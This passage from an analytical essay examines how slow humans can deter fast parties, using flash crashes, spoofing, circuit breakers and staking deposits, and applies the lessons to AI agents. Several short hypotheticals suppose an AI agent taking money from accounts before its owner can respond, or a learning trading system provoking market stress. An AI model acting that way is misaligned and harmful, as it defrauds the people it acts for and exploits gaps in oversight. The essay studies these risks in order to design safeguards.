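The timing carries over most directly. The agent's response lag matters only as a share of the time between the person's chances to act, so the agent doesn't need to be especially fast. If the person makes one decision a day, a lag of 11 hours would be below the 0.46 cutoff in the pricing example. An agent that responds in five seconds is far below it, and making the agent a thousand times faster would change almost nothing. The person would have to make a decision about every 11 seconds to bring the share back up to the cutoff.

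A fast agent could keep a slower person honest. Suppose a company's purchasing agent checks deliveries continuously and moves its orders elsewhere within minutes of a false report. A supplier whose manager reviews the account once a week would gain very little from lying, even if the manager cared only about this week's sales.

The agent could also use its speed to set the terms. In Brown and MacKay's model, the slow firm keeps cooperating while the fast firm takes nearly all the benefit. A supplier might accept lower and lower prices because it immediately lost orders whenever it tried to charge more. If the supplier judged only by its own weekly results, it might never realise that the agent was responding to it. Lasting cooperation between a fast party and a slow one is therefore weak evidence that the slow party is doing well.

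The model is less reassuring about the agent's own honesty. The fast firm keeps its side of the arrangement because its owner seldom rewrites the program. An agent built on a language model makes a new decision at each turn, so its past behaviour may commit it to much less, and its owner can change its instructions at any time. A person who wants to rely on such an agent would need evidence that its rule will stay the same, or a threat of their own that works at human speed.

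Such a threat might have to deter a stronger temptation than in the pricing example. The fast firm there can gain only 1/64 from a week of cheating, which is an eighth of what it normally earns. It also wants its rival to stay in business and keep charging a high price. An agent with access to a bank account may instead seek a single large gain, and whether the threat is enough then depends on the limit worked out earlier.

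Coles's kind of commitment would also fail in many other settings, because being slow or uninformed helps only when the other side does better by moving in the same direction. Coles's rivals did, since their best reply to a high price was to raise their own, though by less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a player who is sure to cooperate is to cheat. Similarly, an agent that knows its owner will not check a shared account until tomorrow has a day to take money and no reason to be more generous.

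Breaches are also easier to see in these markets. Retailers post prices publicly under their own names, so a rival can see both a price cut and who made it. When a breach is hard to notice or trace, as it can be among AI agents, even the fast party has trouble punishing it, so its speed is less of an advantage.

Finally, Brown and MacKay consider an online marketplace that controls how often its sellers can change their prices. If the marketplace values its customers' benefit at least as much as its sellers' profits, it does best by giving no seller an advantage in speed or commitment, which it could do by making everyone reprice at the same intervals. If it gives more weight to profits, it gains by making some sellers faster than others. A marketplace that also sells its own products has a reason to make itself the fastest seller, unless it gives a lot of weight to its customers' benefit.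 Companies that run marketplaces for AI agents would face a similar choice if they also owned some of the agents.

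## Flash crashes and the slow response to them

The retailers in the pricing data took days to react to one another. In financial markets, prices can collapse and recover within minutes, so a flash crash may be over before anyone works out what caused it.

The best-documented flash crash happened in American markets on 6 May 2010. It started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and spread to ordinary shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated it and published a joint report that September.

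### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The market was already dropping, partly because of worries about Greece's finances.

The timeline below draws on the joint report, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes at length. It also uses figures from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, and from *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* by Schapiro (2010), the SEC's chair at the time.

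| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | E-mini prices fall by about 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices steady |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is down 9.16% from the previous day's close |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
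| 3:00 | Most shares have largely recovered |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the fall |

The regulators traced the crash largely to the instructions in the fund's program. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the fund took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using methods that took account of price and time. On 6 May the program sold that many in about 20 minutes.

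High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and seldom hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

All this trading made the fund's program sell faster. If volume doubles from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 to 1,800, even if the extra trades are the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

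Meanwhile, standing orders to buy had fallen by 2:45:28 to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had 40,000 to sell, nearly 40 times what those orders could absorb.

### A five-second pause

The exchange's software paused trading because it detected that a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push the price down by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, the same method it used to start each trading day.

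Few people could have understood the situation in five seconds. The pause more likely helped by interrupting the automatic selling and giving buyers' programs time to place new orders. Regulators later introduced wider trading halts.

The timing strongly suggests that the pause stopped the fall in futures, but another possible explanation is a change in the data feed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same title), found that reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery began almost immediately. Until then, traders may have held back because they could not tell which prices were current. Aldrich and his colleagues call this evidence preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary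 for the feed to correct itself.

The pause also covered only one market. More than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in a falling share, but CME Group says orders moved to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers.

Automated systems executed some of those orders against "stub quotes", offers to buy at absurd prices such as a cent. Trading firms post these to meet a formal duty to quote a price and never expect anyone to accept them. Schapiro told Congress that human involvement would probably have prevented such trades.

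### Cancelling the trades

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel share trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. They ultimately cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

This remedy left out many people who had sold at terrible prices. For a share worth $40, the cutoff was $16, so someone who sold at $15 got the share back, while someone who sold at $17 lost more than half its value and got nothing back.

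Canceling trades can also discourage the buyers that a falling market needs. A firm that buys a share at $15 and resells it at $35 makes $20. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't have, and may need to pay $40 to replace it. The joint report warned that uncertainty about which trades would stand could make firms less willing to trade in a crisis. So a slow remedy can make a crash worse if traders know it might come but can't predict how it will work.

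Still, cancelling trades was far easier than finding a culprit. The exchanges had a record of every trade and could apply one rule to all of them, without deciding who had done anything wrong.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identify the account behind each E-mini trade. Among accounts that had bought and sold steadily over the previous three days without building up large positions, they classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They compared how these accounts' second-by-second holdings moved with prices before and during the crash.

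The pattern did not change significantly while prices fell. The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the smaller intermediaries' never exceeded 1,500. Neither group had ever taken on enough risk to absorb a 75,000-contract sale.

The high-frequency traders still added to the selling shortly before the pause, when they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. A draft of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2010), had concluded that high-frequency trading appeared to have made the fall worse. This fits the published finding, since traders can make a crash worse without changing how they trade.

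High-frequency traders' usual behaviour included profiting from slower traders. When news pushes a price up, a fast trader can accept a slower trader's offer to sell at the old price before the slower trader withdraws it. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34% of all purchases that accepted a standing offer, but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. Kirilenko and colleagues consider this consistent with fast traders accepting outdated offers, although the researchers could not see orders that never led to a trade.

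Someone who loses money this way has no good way to retaliate, because the exchange doesn't reveal who took the offer and taking it broke no rule. The slower trader can only offer worse prices or leave. If many leave at once, few buyers remain to absorb a large sale, so a response that makes sense for each trader can make the whole market more fragile.

### Nearly five years to an arrest

One person, Navinder Sarao, faced punishment in connection with the crash. He traded E-minis from London and used spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The table compares how long each official response took, counting from the start of the steep fall.

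| Response | Date | Time since the fall began |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | 6 May 2010 | about four minutes |
| Decision to cancel trades | 6 May 2010, after the close | over an hour |
| Joint report | 30 September 2010 | nearly five months |
| Sarao's arrest | 21 April 2015 | nearly five years |
| Guilty plea | November 2016 | six and a half years |
| Sentence | January 2020 | over nine and a half years |

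The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how Sarao had a standard trading program modified to place four to six very large sell orders at once, each at least three price steps above the best available offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, which kept them visible but out of buyers' reach. The orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with seven for other traders' orders, and the program cancelled more than 99% of them without a sale.

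Other traders saw what looked like a wave of sellers. Many used programs that watched for this kind of imbalance and traded on it, so the price tended to drop. Sarao sold while his false orders were in place, bought back at the lower price, then removed the orders and profited again from the rebound. As with the price-matching programs that Schwartz calls gullible, the victims' speed did not protect them, because their reactions were easy to predict.

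Detection was not the main cause of the delay. Other traders could see only the total number of contracts on offer at each price, but the exchange and Sarao's broker knew which account was placing the orders. They had noticed his frequent cancellations by March 2010, according to the National Law Review (2015). The exchange had already contacted him in March 2009 about orders he placed and cancelled before the market opened (Business Insider, *The trader allegedly connected to the 2010 'Flash Crash' supposedly bragged about*). It wrote to him about such orders again on 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. Later that month, he told his broker that he had called the exchange and "told em to kiss my ass".

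Deciding what to do took much longer. A US law specifically against spoofing took effect only in July 2011, so the CFTC had to treat his earlier orders as market manipulation. The case against him also seems to have needed outside help, since Hagens Berman, a law firm, says a whistleblower it represented prompted the case.

Sarao was still trading in April 2015. The CFTC counted at least 442 days on which he had used the program and estimated his total trading profits since 2010 at about $40 million, some of which he might have earned honestly. The threat of punishment, which took five years to carry out, did not deter him, and for most of that time nobody made him stop.

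The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a settlement in which Sarao agreed to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a penalty of twice that amount. The court also banned him from trading for life. Prosecutors had originally brought charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, but he helped them identify other market cheats. He served four months in jail after his arrest and was sentenced to one year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

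Delay makes even a large fine a weaker deterrent. Suppose a cheat who gets caught must pay three times the gain, as in Sarao's settlement, and cares only about money. If payment is immediate, the fine deters cheating when the chance of getting caught is above one in three. If payment comes five years later and the discount rate r is 0.1 per year, the fine counts for only 61% as much, and the chance has to be above 55%. A court can make up for some of its slowness by demanding more, but an injured trader can't if all they can do is stop dealing with the cheat.

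### The dispute over Sarao's part in the crash

On 6 May, Sarao ran his program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m., New York time. By the end it was displaying 3,600 contracts for sale, almost as many as all the buy orders in the market. The CFTC calculated that these false orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders during that period, in which the price fell by 3.6%.

In the settlement, Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The CFTC had linked this imbalance to a sudden shortage of buyers, which it linked, along with other events, to the crash. So even in the regulator's account, he was one contributor to one of several causes. Because he made the admission as part of a deal, it is also weaker evidence than an independent finding would be.

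The timing is a problem for the theory that he caused the crash. He removed the layered orders at 2:40:12, a minute or two before the steepest fall began. But he kept placing smaller false orders by hand until 2:45, cancelling nearly all of them. According to the criminal complaint, which BrokeAndBroker quotes, he made about $879,000 that day. He had made about $877,000 two days earlier, when there was no crash.

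Aldrich and colleagues tested the theory with records of the E-mini order book accurate to a thousandth of a second. Government experts had concluded that large imbalances in the order book, even at prices far from the current one, significantly affected later prices, but Aldrich and colleagues found almost no such effect. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and found that the joint report's original explanation, a nervous market hit by one badly managed sale, was enough to account for it. They added that because trading programs' rules are secret, nobody can rule out that one program reacted to his orders and set off others in turn.

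Fortune's *Soon to be extradited flash crash trader faces 350 years in jail* (2016) reports that the British judge who approved Sarao's extradition also questioned his alleged role in the crash, but noted that the day of the crash was just one of 400 trading days in the American case. In *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, the lawyer Steven Lofchie pointed out that only one of the more than 800 days on which Sarao traded had a crash. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the same false orders could do more damage when buyers were already scarce.

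There is strong evidence that Sarao manipulated prices, but only weak evidence that the crash would not have happened without him. After years of work with complete trading records, investigators could identify who had broken the rules but not how much of the harm he had caused. That would be a serious problem for any automatic retaliation system that tried to match the punishment to the damage.

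### Firms that could not stop their own programs

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had missed one of its eight servers when installing new software. The new software reused an old setting, and on that server the setting switched on a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program no longer kept track of which orders it had already filled, so it kept sending more.

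While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades involving 397 million shares. It had received 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the system did not present them as warnings and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old program there as well.

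Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Responding in five minutes instead of 45 would have saved most of the money, but the engineers would have had to switch everything off before they understood the fault. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss.

European shares fell suddenly on 2 May 2022 after a trader at Citigroup in London, who meant to sell $58 million of shares, entered the number in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a program that would sell it gradually over the day. A pop-up window had displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all at once.

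The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and Stockholm's main index briefly fell by about 8%. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million two years later. The automatic block applied deterrence by denial to a mistake. It was partial but instant, and it kept far more shares off the market than the trader's cancellation could have recovered.

Nobody at Knight or Citigroup was trying to cheat, so a threat of retaliation could not have prevented either episode. Fines can still encourage firms to build better controls, because firms decide on their controls months in advance and at human speed.

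On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices dropped sharply after President Trump announced new tariffs on China. Many customers had borrowed to make their bets, and exchanges' programs automatically close such positions when the collateral no longer covers the loan, even if the customer hasn't chosen to sell. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in positions closed this way within a day. Some assets pledged as collateral fell much further on the exchange Binance than elsewhere, and Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. It could do this without undoing any trades, but only because it was solvent and willing to pay.

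### Price jumps faster than a person can react

Smaller crashes may be far more common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted one whenever a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

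They also reported that the statistical pattern of these events changed for those shorter than about 0.65 seconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to recognise checkmate. They took this as a sign that the market had switched to one in which only machines interact, because people no longer have time to step in.

Other work casts doubt on that interpretation. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) had already linked most such events to a type of order that American rules allow traders to send to several exchanges at the same time. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of the cases studied. An order to buy or sell immediately at any price can use up all the nearby offers in a few milliseconds, which looks like a struggle between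 fast programs even if one large, careless order caused nearly all of the price change.

The number of jumps is therefore poor evidence that programs often drive each other into crashes. It is better evidence about response lags, because the whole price change happened before a person could have reacted, whatever the cause. In the study by Braun and colleagues, fewer than 40% of the prices fully recovered within the next 100 trades, so someone who traded at the wrong moment could not count on the market to correct itself.

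### Programs that learn to cause trouble

These crashes mostly involved programs that followed fixed instructions. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about trading systems that learn for themselves. Such a system might learn that it makes more money during market stress, and then act in ways that make stress more likely, without anyone telling it to.

That would be closer to a breach of trust than a typing mistake is, but it might be harder to punish than spoofing. American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel, and the CFTC had evidence of Sarao's intent in his emails. He had asked a programmer for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order whenever the market price came close to it. If a program had learned the same trick through trial and error, there would be no such email. Investigators could still identify the account's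 owner, but they might have to show that the owner knew what the program was doing, which could take even longer than it took to reach Sarao.

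## Circuit breakers and other imposed delays

After the 2010 crash, American regulators slowed the machines because people can't be trained to react in milliseconds. Some of their rules stop trading for minutes once prices have moved far enough. Certain exchanges also delay orders at all times. Outside the stock market, a deposit can have a similar effect. A fast party can act freely, but some of its money is held until slower parties have had time to check what it did.

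### Halting the whole American market

American exchanges stop all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three thresholds.

| Fall in the index | When the rule applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
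| 20% | Any time | The market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the market keeps falling after the 7% halt, trading continues until the index is down 13%.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and their industry regulator, describes the process. A central data processor receives a new index value every second. When the value crosses a threshold, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each one halts trading in the shares it lists. During the halt, traders can cancel their orders or enter new ones for an auction that sets the reopening price.

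On the New York Stock Exchange, a market maker can run that auction by hand in difficult conditions, even if it takes longer than 15 minutes. At its sister exchange NYSE Arca, software looks for a price within set limits and, if it can't find one, widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. Software handles the steps that have to happen within seconds, and people get at least 15 minutes to decide what to do.

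### Limits on a single share

In 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The crash that year didn't quite reach it, so share trading never halted. The SEC later approved the lower thresholds described above and a separate rule for individual shares, called limit-up/limit-down.

According to the LULD Operating Committee, the rule sets a band of allowed prices around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either way, and it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. Before then, a share that has averaged $40 cannot trade below $38 or above $42.

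If the price falls and the lowest offer to sell reaches $38, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the offers at that price. If they don't, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

Most of these blockages clear quickly. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), shares hit the edge of their band 97,195 times that year, but trading paused only 10,763 times, about once for every nine hits. Trading programs probably resolve most of the rest, since 15 seconds is very little time for a person who isn't already watching the share.

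Because the band follows the recent average, it stops sudden moves better than gradual ones. A share that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes could lose more than a fifth of its value in half an hour without reaching the edge of its band. Anyone trying to push a price down could avoid a pause by doing so gradually.

The night-time version of the rule has no automatic pause, though a short pause is less useful when few people are awake to use it. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that American exchanges planned to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, mostly for overseas investors. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved fixed bands for most shares, reaching 20% beyond the day's closing price and a later evening price. If a share gets stuck at its limit, the main exchange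 may halt trading in it, but the halt then lasts until the night session ends, when more buyers and sellers should be available.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide rule had stopped trading on only one day, in 1997, before the pandemic triggered it four times in ten days. The table uses the Working Group's figures, which measure each fall from the previous close.

| Date | Time the index was down 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
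|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts mostly worked as designed. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. But the futures exchange, CME, didn't receive the automatic alert. Its staff waited to hear about each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading manually, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

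It is harder to say whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they seemed to calm the market without doing harm, because prices swung less after each reopening. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, when prices usually swing most, so prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway. The group itself was made up of the exchanges that ran the halts and advisers from large trading and investment firms.

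Other studies of the same days in March 2020 give a mixed picture. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices became more volatile and trading more expensive just after the market reopened, but that trading volume also rose, with more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest. It concludes that the halts helped on balance. Hui Chen, a finance professor, told MIT Sloan that he saw no obvious signs of a broken market before the halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them. Neither view can be checked against what would have happened without the halts.

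### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% in either direction, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The regulator said the rule would give investors a cooling-off period and keep trading programs from amplifying price swings, according to Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016).

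On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, then resumed, and the market was shut for the day by 1:33. On 7 January, the first halt lasted from 9:42 to 9:57 a.m., according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), and a second HKEX notice lists the market as closed for the day from 9:58. Investors could trade for about a quarter of an hour that day.

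Tang (2016) reports that the halts took effect late because the exchanges needed time to calculate the index and stop their systems. Trades went through until 9:43:02, when the index was down 5.38%, and until 9:59:09, when it was down 7.21%.

The regulator suspended the rule that evening and admitted that the rule had made the market more volatile, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016). The rule's design probably contributed. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so at once.

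The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997. On 27 October, its stock market halted for 30 minutes when the Dow was down about 4.5%, and closed for the day when it was down about 7%. Observers suspected that having the two thresholds so close together had added to the selling, and the exchanges later replaced them with thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

The breaker may not have been the only cause of the Chinese falls, though. A ban on share sales by companies' largest shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, and there were rumours of enormous sales. Right after the market closed on 7 January, the regulator announced new limits on those sales. It removed the breaker and addressed the rumours at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell how much either mattered.

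### The rush to sell before a halt

China's experience made many people take the "magnet effect" more seriously. This is the theory that traders who expect a halt will rush to sell before it starts, which helps cause it.

Suppose an investor needs to sell some shares today and would normally spread the sale over an hour. Selling everything at once would lower the price they get by 1%. If a circuit breaker closes the market before they finish, they have to hold the remaining shares overnight, a risk they would pay 5% to avoid. They should sell immediately if the chance of a closure is above 20%. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and being stuck would cost them 1.5%, they should rush only if the chance is above 67%. But each investor who sells early pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely for everybody else.

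The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled a similar idea in 1994, and Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors dislike holding shares that they won't be able to sell during a halt, so the price has to fall to attract buyers. They found that, as the model predicts, E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 became more volatile, more heavily traded and more likely to fall sharply as the market approached a threshold. Falling markets tend to be volatile and busy anyway, so this evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the breaker caused these changes.

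*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, had a better comparison. It studied Chinese index futures second by second during the four days the breaker was in force and the ten trading days before. With the breaker in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold. The study found no such link in the earlier period, even though the index once moved far enough to have triggered a halt. Demand to trade immediately also rose before the halts, but the supply of standing orders did not.

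That is some of the best evidence for the effect, but it covers only two crashes. Jian and colleagues also found no increase in ordinary volatility or in the chance that the next price change would be a fall. They assume no important news came out in those four days, but the rumours about large shareholders make that doubtful.

Evidence from March 2020 mostly suggests that trading calms, rather than intensifies, as a halt approaches. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the American halts. In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trading became lighter and steadier near the limit in most of the nine halts they examined from that month, across six countries. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reported that the S&P 500 came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold on 16 March but never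 reached it.

The effect therefore seems to depend on the design. A 15-minute halt with the next threshold six points away gives people much less reason to rush than the threat of being locked in until the next day. Chen recommends wider thresholds in normally volatile markets, and closing a market only when it shows signs of having stopped working. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering the halt by volatility instead of price, which reduces the magnet effect in its model.

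The same problem could affect any rule that freezes a suspected cheat. If the cheat can predict the freeze, it has a reason to take as much as it can first.

### Delays that act all the time

A permanent delay avoids the rush because there is no threshold to beat. The best-known example is at IEX, an American stock exchange, where incoming orders pass through about 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This delays them by 350 microseconds, or about a third of a millisecond.

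IEX's delay protects orders whose price the exchange updates automatically to follow the wider market. If a share's price rises on other exchanges, a fast trader might try to buy on IEX at the old price, but IEX updates the order before the trader's delayed message arrives. The delay doesn't help an ordinary order with a fixed price, because its owner's message to cancel it is delayed too.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a bigger change, called frequent batch auctions. Exchanges today process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Under the proposal, they would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

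Suppose ten equally fast traders learn at the same moment that a share offered at $10 is now worth $10.05. The trader who made the offer tries to cancel it, while the other nine try to buy. In today's system, exchanges process messages in the order they arrive, so the seller cancels too late nine times out of ten. In a batch auction, the seller has until the end of the interval to cancel. Even if the seller misses that deadline, the nine buyers have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up to about $10.05.

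Being slightly faster is also worth much less. If one trader is a millisecond slower than another, the gap matters only when news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, which is 1% of the time with a 100-millisecond interval.

These delays are too short to give a person time to think. In the laboratory games, people took about 0.62 seconds to retaliate, roughly 1,800 times as long as the IEX delay and six times as long as the auction interval. If someone needs a minute to decide, the auctions would have to be 100 minutes apart for that person to be at a disadvantage in only 1% of cases.

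| Delay | Length | What it does | Can a person use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX cable | 350 microseconds | Lets the exchange update certain orders before a fast trader reaches them | No |
| Batch auction | about 0.1 seconds | Makes traders compete on price instead of speed | No |
| Limit state in one share | up to 15 seconds | Lets orders at the limit clear | Only someone already watching |
| Pause in one share | 5 minutes or more | Stops trading before an auction | Yes, for a simple decision |
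| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes or more | Stops trading everywhere | Yes |

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange and found that these races made up about a fifth of trading in the largest shares. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The evidence that exchanges want to end these races is weaker. NYSE American copied the IEX delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

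### What a pause cannot do

The strongest evidence that a pause can protect cooperation comes from Calford and Oprea's market-entry game, where stopping the clock after each entry brought players close to the best joint result.

But besides having that pause, each player knew who had moved, because there was only one opponent, and had a clear interest in responding. A stock market halt offers neither advantage. It gives everyone time to see that prices have collapsed and to decide whether to buy, but traders still don't know whose orders caused the fall. The exchange may know, but as Sarao's case showed, it can still take years for anyone to act.

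A pause also doesn't make the victim more willing to punish. If a company would lose its only supplier by retaliating, it will probably be as reluctant after 15 minutes as it was at the start. Taking a deposit in advance helps, because the victim can collect it without giving anything up.

### Deposits held longer than the response lag

Suppose an agent has to leave a deposit D before it can deal with others, and loses it if somebody proves that it cheated. If cheating brings in g and q is the chance of proving it before the agent can withdraw the deposit, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

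qD ≥ g.

Punishment can come late, as long as the deposit hasn't been returned. Suppose g is 100 and victims can eventually prove 80% of breaches, taking five days on average, with the same chance of success each day. If the cheater asks for its deposit back immediately after the breach, the table shows how the deposit needed to deter cheating changes with the waiting period.

| Wait before withdrawal | Chance of proof in time | Smallest deposit that works |
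|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No deposit is enough |
| 1 day | 15% | 690 |
| 5 days | 51% | 198 |
| 10 days | 69% | 145 |
| 30 days | 80% | 125 |

Waiting longer is usually cheaper for honest agents than paying a larger deposit. At 5% annual interest, tying up 690 costs about 35 a year, while tying up 125 costs about 6. If a caught cheater must also return the 100 it took, a deposit of about 25 is enough with the 30-day wait.

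The threat to end a relationship is much weaker at this delay. In the earlier example, with r at 0.1 per day and y at 4, the threat could protect a prize of only 3 when the lag was 30 days. Most of that weakness came from the chance that the relationship would end before the punishment arrived. A deposit remains after the relationship ends, so a month's delay reduces its value to the cheater only by the interest, about 0.4%.

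However, the deposit has to cover everything the agent could take before someone stops it. An agent with a deposit of 125 could take 100 from each of ten accounts within a second and still profit after losing the deposit. Adding a spending limit solves this by capping the loss. Under the earlier limit of 5 a day, with a three-day response, the agent can take at most 15, so a deposit of about 19 is enough if the chance of proving the theft is 80%.

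Someone also has to judge the evidence. If the judge is often wrong, honest agents lose their deposits, and if the judge is the victim, it has a reason to accuse them falsely.

### How Ethereum does it

Ethereum, a public blockchain for trading and storing digital money, has used deposits of this kind since 2020. The computers that propose and vote on new entries to its shared record, called validators, must each deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. A validator that signs two conflicting votes could help someone rewrite the record and spend the same money twice.

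This offence is unusually easy to prove because the two signed messages are the evidence, and only someone with the validator's key could have signed them. Anyone who finds the messages can submit them, and the software then takes part of the deposit and expels the validator. The punishment therefore doesn't require an investigation or someone brave enough to retaliate.

A validator that leaves voluntarily waits in a queue, then at least about 27 more hours, before it can withdraw. Evidence that arrives after the withdrawal is too late to penalize it. An expelled validator has to wait about 36 days. Halfway through, the software takes a second penalty from its deposit. The percentage taken is three times the share of all deposits held by validators expelled within 18 days before or after its own expulsion. If those validators hold 1% of all deposits, each loses about 3% of its own, or roughly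 one ether out of 32, and if they hold a third, each loses its whole deposit.

The delay lets the software measure how large the attack was before it sets the punishment. One validator acting alone can do little damage and loses little, especially since an upgrade in May 2025 cut the immediate penalty from 1 ether to less than 0.01 ether. The small penalty also protects honest operators, because most offenders so far seem to have run the same key on two machines by mistake.

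The system punishes only a narrow range of bad behaviour. It doesn't punish a validator for reordering other people's transactions for profit, for example, because that leaves no conflicting signatures. A former validator that has already withdrawn its deposit can also sign a false version of the past without penalty. To guard against this, computers joining the network start from a recent copy of the record from a source they trust.

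### Brakes and deposits for AI agents

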